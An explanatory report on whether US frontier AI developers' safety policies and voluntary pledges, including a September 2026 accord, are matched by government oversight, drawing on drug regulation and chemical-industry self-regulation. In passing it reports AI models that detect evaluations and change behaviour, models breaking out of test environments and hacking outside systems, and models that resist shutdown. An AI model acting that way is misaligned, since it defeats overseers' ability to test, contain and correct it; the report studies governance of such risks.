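# Whether leading AI companies' safety commitments are matched by government oversight

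## What would it take for government oversight to match a company's promise?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States have made many public promises about safety. They have said they will test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, restrict the risky ones and report what they find. They have also made promises about jobs, children and the electricity their data centres use. Federal and state governments have powers over these companies, many of them written for other purposes. Government oversight means a public body's power to set requirements, obtain information, order changes and punish breaches. Some of the companies' promises are backed by such power, while others are voluntary.

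Most of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The group changes as models improve, and laws define it differently, but it usually includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Leaders of all five signed the September accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits, on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists a sixth executive, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company matters here mainly because it sells the industry its chips.

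### Promises, standards, laws and licences

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Major AI companies gave the White House a set of these in 2023. Frontier developers also publish frontier safety policies, which are their own rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if they find them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy.

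Such policies rely on pre-release testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers can use it. The company may do this itself or bring in an external evaluator, an outside person or body that tests its models or audits its safety controls. It may also write a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the accord that OpenAI sometimes decides not to train a model and that it wants to be able to make "very confident safety cases", according to Rugaber and colleagues. A company can change or drop any of these measures when it likes.

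A standard is an agreed description of good practice, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless a statute or contract requires them to.

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees. Publishing a safety policy began as a voluntary practice. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require the largest frontier developers to publish one and to report critical safety incidents.

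Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until the government permits it. Altman proposed something close to this in May 2023, when he asked a Senate committee for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Wheeler, 2023, *The three challenges of AI regulation*). *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that government approval of frontier AI deserves serious consideration, but it also sets out substantial groundwork that should come first.

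### Five tests of a match

A public rule matches a company's promise to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. The rule covers the same subject as the promise. A duty to report accidents does not match a promise to test models before release.
2. The rule binds the company, which cannot opt out or rewrite it.
3. Outsiders check what the company does, without having to take its word.
4. A public body can order the company to stop, or to fix the problem.
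5. A breach carries a penalty.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses an account of accountability from political theory that has three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. To match a company's promise, a rule must also cover the same subject, because a strict, well-enforced law on a related subject does not enforce the promise. These tests measure only how closely a rule matches a promise, so a rule could pass all of them and still be bad policy.

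### How the tests work for a new drug

If a company claims that its new heart drug is safe and effective, American law requires it to submit evidence before selling the drug across state lines. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires an approved application, which must contain full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which handles applications for the health secretary, must refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency lacks the information to tell.

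According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, drug companies run the trials and the agency does not test drugs itself. Its physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the company's data. They generally expect two well-designed trials, so that chance or bias in one does not decide the outcome. Inspectors also visit the trial sites to look for faked, manipulated or withheld data, as FDA's *Step 4* describes. The FDA inspects the factory before approval and monitors the drug for years afterwards. This oversight depends on access to all the evidence and on staff who can understand it, but does not require the government to repeat the experiments.

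The FDA can stop a drug well before it is sold. A company that wants to test a drug on people must first send the agency its study design and earlier results, then wait 30 days. The agency can block or halt the trial at any time with a "clinical hold" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. It can also withdraw an approval after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. If the health secretary finds an imminent hazard to public health, the secretary can suspend the approval immediately, but may not delegate that decision. The company can appeal a refusal or withdrawal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days, but the court must accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

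The U.S. Code's *Prohibited Acts and Penalties* chapter prohibits selling a drug in breach of the approval rule. The Code's *Injunction proceedings* section lets a court order the violator to stop, and the penalties next to it include up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. For a repeat offence or an intent to defraud, the limits rise to three years and $10,000. Those fines are trivial for a drug company. Civil penalties for neglecting certain duties after approval, such as a required risk-management plan, can reach $10 million, and losing the right to sell a successful drug would usually hurt the company far more.

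This system is slow. The FDA takes six to ten months to decide on a complete application, after development that may already have taken years. But since 1992 an accelerated route has let some drugs for serious conditions reach patients on early evidence, provided that the company runs follow-up trials. The FDA may withdraw approval if those trials don't confirm the drug's benefit.

Applying the drug model to AI is harder. Rost points out that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate what is being overseen, and that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, which drugs cannot do. A rule might therefore pass all five tests on paper while the outside check reveals much less than it does for drugs. Rost rates the FDA's regime for medical devices that use AI as "strong" on accountability, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional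 design of six arrangements. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot show whether weak institutions or more capable technology explain the pattern.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of codes that every member had to adopt. One code promised continuing cuts in pollution from members' plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* how the programme ran before 2002. Each year, every member assessed its own progress and sent the association the assessment, signed by its chief executive. Members did not need outside certification and faced no penalty for falling short. Government officials could enforce the legal minimum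 at the plants, but not the companies' promise to exceed it.

It is hard to tell whether the programme made plants cleaner, because companies chose whether to join. Those with the worst problems might have joined to learn from others, or those already cleaning up might have joined for the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that did not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unconnected with Louisiana.

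Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, plants in the programme did not reduce their pollution intensity (pollution relative to plant size) compared with similar plants outside it. In several versions of the analysis, participation raised toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel about a year of the sector's usual improvement.

An earlier study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, had pointed in the same direction on weaker statistical evidence. Members improved more slowly in one of its models, but membership had no significant effect in another. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The industry responded in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management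 system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. That is a fair point, because the studies measured a programme without outside checks or penalties and cannot show how one with both would have performed.

Stockbrokers work under such an arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body, but as Ramzanali and Lenhart stress, it enforces federal securities law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees and approves its work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA for AI in the summer of 2026, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with federal oversight. "Self-regulation" can therefore mean anything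 from a signed form to a body that applies Acts of Congress, so it matters a great deal which one a company means.

### Who could oversee AI in the United States

No single American institution has charge of AI. Several hold a piece of the power:

- Congress can pass laws that bind companies nationwide, create agencies, and displace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption.
- The President can direct federal agencies by executive order, within the powers that the Constitution and existing statutes give.
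- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a public promise.
- State legislatures can write rules for companies that do business in their states, unless federal law displaces them.
- State attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under state law.
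- Courts hearing private suits can award damages or order a company to change its conduct, usually after somebody has suffered harm.

These powers can come from unexpected sources. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, described the Federal Trade Commission as the body charged with enforcing that year's White House commitments, even though companies had made them voluntarily. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government did this without any standing rule on the safety of AI models. Legal scholars whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than a statute.

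### The argument over voluntary rules

*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes American leaders who have switched between promoting AI, letting the industry regulate itself, and demanding strict approval before release.

People who favour voluntary rules usually begin by pointing out that a company can revise its safety policy as soon as it learns something new, while a statute may take years to pass and longer to amend. In *Artificial intelligence another reason new digital agency* (2023), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who wants a new agency, acknowledged this mismatch. He contrasted the "torrid pace" of AI with the "torpid processes" for protecting the public, but thought private oversight was no better prepared than public oversight. The engineers who trained a model also know things about it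 that no official does, so a rule written without them may address the wrong danger. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, and he counted safety work as part of that innovation.

Self-interest may help too. One company's disaster can discredit a whole industry, as Bhopal did to the chemical industry, so each company has a reason to watch the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the nuclear power industry built a system of mutual policing in reaction to events, and suggests that AI companies could build theirs before an accident. In theoretical work that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger discuss, enough firms may follow a code to make it credible even while others cheat, because they expect stricter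 regulation if the code fails. This argument holds only if the government looks ready to step in.

Others doubt how much a government could do. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, writes that no single jurisdiction can limit what AI can do, because the relevant knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale, and that some attempts would be counterproductive. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* suggests that a self-regulatory model might succeed politically where a California bill could not. The bill would have set up a state division to enforce standards on AI developers, but it met industry opposition and changed drastically.

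Critics reply that companies find safety promises harder to keep once they become expensive. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers to rivals, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. Thomas quotes Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, as seeing little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view good intentions are not enough, so Thomas proposes that the industry write binding rules under government oversight.

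Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three weaknesses of industry self-regulation, all of which apply beyond chemicals. Free riders benefit from the industry's good name without contributing to it. Adverse selection means that the companies with the most to hide may have the most to gain from joining. Moral hazard arises when members relax their efforts because membership protects them. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* predicts a "race to the bottom" without enforceable common standards. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models in use, ranks pure self-regulation last and finds that three of the measures it considers could not work without a trusted outside verifier. It finds one comparative advantage for self-regulation, in keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring.

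The accord has revived this debate. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

A law helps only if officials are willing to use it. Regulatory capture bends regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public, and it can affect a powerful agency as easily as a weak one. Officials can also face pressure from economic dependence, the degree to which growth, share prices, jobs or public revenue would fall if AI companies and their investors spent less. Under that pressure, they might hold back from using the law even if no lobbyist asked them to. According to Rugaber and colleagues, investment in data centres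 has already boosted the American economy and lifted the stock market. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

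## What have the leading AI companies promised on safety?

AI companies have made safety promises in two forms. Each frontier developer writes its own safety policy, which it can amend. Groups of companies have also agreed on much shorter texts with governments, in 2023, 2024 and 2026. These texts depend on the companies' own policies, because a company that promises a government that it will limit dangerous models still has to decide what the limits are.

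### How a frontier safety policy works

No company can test a model for every possible harm. It therefore picks a few dangers serious enough to justify delaying a product, and decides in advance what to do about them. A typical policy has five steps:

1. The company names a danger, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. Answering biology questions would be too low a bar, since textbooks do that. Guiding a beginner through the whole process would be a more plausible one.
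3. It tests the model. Testers might set it laboratory problems, or give volunteers a task with and without its help and compare the results. Careful testers raise the alarm somewhat below the threshold, because a test can miss abilities that a clever user would later draw out.
4. It applies safeguards once the model reaches the threshold. Some block misuse, for example by filtering answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, since a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.
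5. It holds back if the safeguards are not ready. Depending on the policy and the danger, that can mean delaying a release or stopping work on the model.

A vague threshold lets a company conclude that no model has reached it. Without a rule on when to withhold a model, the company can find a danger and release the model anyway.

### Five companies' policies

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta's Frontier AI Framework and a draft of xAI's Risk Management Framework came out in February 2025. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each edition, and later amendments may have changed the details. Meta released a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with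 its Muse Spark model in April 2026, but the table shows the 2025 edition, which had an unusually plain rule on stopping.

| Company and edition | Main dangers | Threshold | Required response | When it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Written descriptions of an ability | Safeguards that Anthropic thinks it can manage alone, and regular risk reports | Delays development if it believes it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
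| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist control | "Critical Capability Levels" | A safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use for some research abilities | Withholds release until its own reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable |
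| Meta (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | How far the model helps somebody carry out a catastrophic scenario | At High, measures to lower the risk; at Critical, access for a few experts only | Withholds release at High and stops development at Critical |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Scores on named tests | Filters and training to refuse dangerous requests | Sets maximum scores for release, and may shut a system down in an emergency |

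xAI set the most specific targets. Before release, its model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests that xAI restricts. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it should lie less than half the time. An outsider could check such figures, which is a real advantage. But a model that lies in 45 percent of the test's cases would pass, and a good score on one test may reveal little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

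The other four companies describe thresholds in words such as "significant" and "meaningful". Such wording can cover dangers that no existing test measures well. It also leaves the company's own staff to decide whether a threshold has been met, and they know that a finding of danger will cost their employer money.

### How two companies handled help with biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for models that could help amateurs make known weapons. Under the policy Anthropic followed through 2025, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available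 in 2021. A company that instead compared each model only with the one before might find a small improvement every time and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. Anthropic had run a trial in which people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and a written plan is far from a working weapon, so the trial did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold. The stricter rules included classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, and tighter security around the model's weights.

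OpenAI made much the same decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. One automated monitor checked whether a conversation concerned biology, and a second judged whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban users who sought help causing such harm.

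Both companies took extra precautions before they had proof of danger, so the thresholds seem to have affected what they did. These cases are weaker evidence of whether either company would hold back a valuable product for long, because each had its safeguards ready and put its product on sale.

The companies differ more over the next level of danger. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon with no human involved. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's old policy set a comparable threshold at substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and required the company to pause if safeguards fell short. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026.

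### What the companies added and loosened in 2025 and 2026

Some revisions extended the policies to new dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improving AI a separate category. That September Google DeepMind expanded its policy to cover models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also said more about models that might interfere with their operators' ability to redirect them or shut them down.

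OpenAI's revision also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework, leaving political misuse to its other rules. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind had similarly warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

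Anthropic narrowed a security promise in May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4. Level 3 security would no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with privileged access who tries to steal a model's weights.

The largest retreat came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. The 2023 version did allow looser limits in an emergency, if a reckless actor was scaling up dangerously, and in version 2 Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without comparable ones. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest protections are now in the second group. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that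 it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company in a close race could reasonably doubt that it was in the lead, so this condition may seldom be met.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic also found its thresholds less clear in practice than it had hoped, because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. The strongest security in its plans might be impossible without government help. In place of the old promise, it offered more disclosure through a public roadmap of safety goals and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

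Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in *Time* in February 2026 that without fixed thresholds, risk might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The old promise was valuable because outsiders could recognise a breach. Outsiders can read a risk report and disagree with it, but the report alone doesn't commit Anthropic to stop.

OpenAI moved in the other direction later in the year, after its models had broken out of test environments and the company had twice paused some of its training. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, set out rules for the period before a product exists:

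- Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers.
- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must write safety cases for frontier work.
- A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release.

The 2025 framework mostly concerned what customers might do with a finished model, whereas the new rules treat an unfinished model as a possible danger in itself. Some of the new rules are easy to verify in principle, since an auditor with access could give a halt order and time the response. The rules remain voluntary, though OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

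### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House on July 21, 2023. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The remaining promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms such as bias, and build AI to address problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September.

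The promise to test covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies did not commit to any particular response to a bad result. They said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. So in 2023 both the companies and the government presented voluntary commitments as a temporary measure until there were laws.

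In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which is why Meta and xAI published theirs that month. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and describe how the company would keep its models below them.

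The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Neither the White House text nor the later accord includes such a clear promise. But the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds, and a company that gets close to one can rewrite it. The text was just as flexible on outside scrutiny, requiring companies only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics took part in the process.

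### The September accord

Reports of the September 2026 accord use two names for it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* both give the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, report that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The first appears to be the document's proper title and the second the name Trump used to announce it. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that on the day of the signing Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

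The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. It begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models then undertake to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
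2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

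The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. On legislation, they and Trump said only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues.

Large banks have similar risk controls, with internal auditors, external auditors and a board committee that hears from both. But a bank also has to satisfy government examiners and meet legal standards that it did not write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed a filter to catch only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. Shared standards could prevent this, but the companies had not yet written them when they signed.

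### What the accord leaves out and what was new

None of the four layers sets a capability threshold or requires a company to delay a model. The company must fix the problems it identifies, but the layers don't require it to do so before release. The auditors report to the board and have no duty to inform the public or the government. The layers also don't define what makes an auditor independent, which matters when the company chooses and pays it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that the document had no penalties or timeline.

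Microsoft and Amazon are also missing. Both had joined the 2023 commitments, but Stan reports that they attended the meeting and declined to sign. Both develop their own AI models and run data centres that other developers depend on.

Much of the content was familiar. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, had given a board committee oversight of safety in 2024. The main new element was a shared commitment to an outside check on each company's controls, since the Seoul text had left the role of outsiders open. In 2023 the companies had promised outside testing of models, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. An audit of controls instead examines whether the company would have noticed the danger and whether anybody would have acted.

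The language about hacking was also new. Mascellino links it to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the newspaper is right, people inside OpenAI did raise the alarm, and an internal team would help only if it had the authority to make executives listen. The direct line to the board is the part of the accord that could give it some of that authority.

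### How people judged the accord

Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Duball also quotes him giving reporters a practical reason for relying on the companies, which is that the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. That is a fair point about the government's shortage of expertise, but it applies equally to the external auditors the accord requires.

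Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu interprets as treating the job as done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the technology's risks was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

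The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was mostly favourable toward the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step and sees in it a path toward a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but adds that other questions about governing the technology remain unanswered.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia told Rugaber and colleagues that the leading companies' intentions must match the public interest, and that incidents like the recent hacking would have greater consequences as models improved. Others they interviewed objected to the accord's vague language. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to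 the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans.

Pascal's objection is harder to fix than the complaint about wording. Better drafting could define an independent auditor or require companies to publish the results, but it would not remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. The accord's defenders can answer that six rivals accepted the same four layers together, so none of them bears the cost of the audits alone. That answer works for auditing but not for holding back dangerous models, which the signatories did not promise to do.

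### The overseer and the committee

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. He also suggested a committee of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues report. On October 4 he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Stan lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

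Trump gave the force the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, which is a wider role than supervising the accord. He did not clearly identify the force as the committee he had promised. He has appointed four leaders instead of a single overseer, and there is no sign of a separate 10-member committee.

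The force has no budget and no statutory authority, according to Stan. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's agency had begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and Stan reports that the agency expected to issue formal demands within weeks. The companies would have reason to take a request from Ferguson seriously, even though the force itself cannot punish them.

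The administration followed up on December 3, when members of its AI task force, apparently the same body, met all six signatories and agreed on dates that the accord had lacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the details from a White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also made a weaker commitment, that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review their compliance by the same date.

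The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without an agreed standard to audit against. The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether a company's controls work as intended. The contracts that companies sign with their auditors will largely determine which description they follow.

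## Have the companies kept their safety promises, and who checks?

Until the accord's external auditors report, the evidence on whether companies keep their promises comes from academics, campaigners, journalists and the few evaluators the companies have given access.

### How the 2023 promises held up

The most thorough count, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the oldest promises. It scores the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. xAI was not among them.

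The commitments don't say what a company must do to keep them, so the researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions, which ask whether the company describes how it secures the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024.

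OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM followed with 53, Nvidia and Salesforce with 50, and Cohere with 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37, and Apple scored 13. The average was 53 percent, but it varied widely from one promise to another:

| Promise | Average of 16 companies | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
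|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Study risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
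| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero for protecting model weights in their text but full marks in their table. Protecting weights is the weakest area by either average. The top row overstates the industry's performance because many companies received full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, though they produced none. The eight that did produce them averaged 84 percent.

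A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. The companies had never agreed to publish proof, except in their promise on public reporting. They also have a reasonable excuse for saying little about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their security measures would help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

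The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models.

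The study can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group averaged 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect the promises fitted the first group's business better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that companies making such promises publish evidence of what they did, perhaps six months later. The September accord doesn't require this.

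### The July 2026 scorecard

Most of the changes to frontier safety policies came after the study's cut-off. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. OpenAI had fallen from a C+ in the previous edition and xAI from a D, while Meta had risen from a D. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

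OpenAI's 83 percent in one exercise and C in the other measure different things, so they don't show that it got worse. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised, while the institute's panel judged whether its safety work was good enough. The panellists chose their own weights, so a panel less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades. The institute keeps each panellist's grades confidential.

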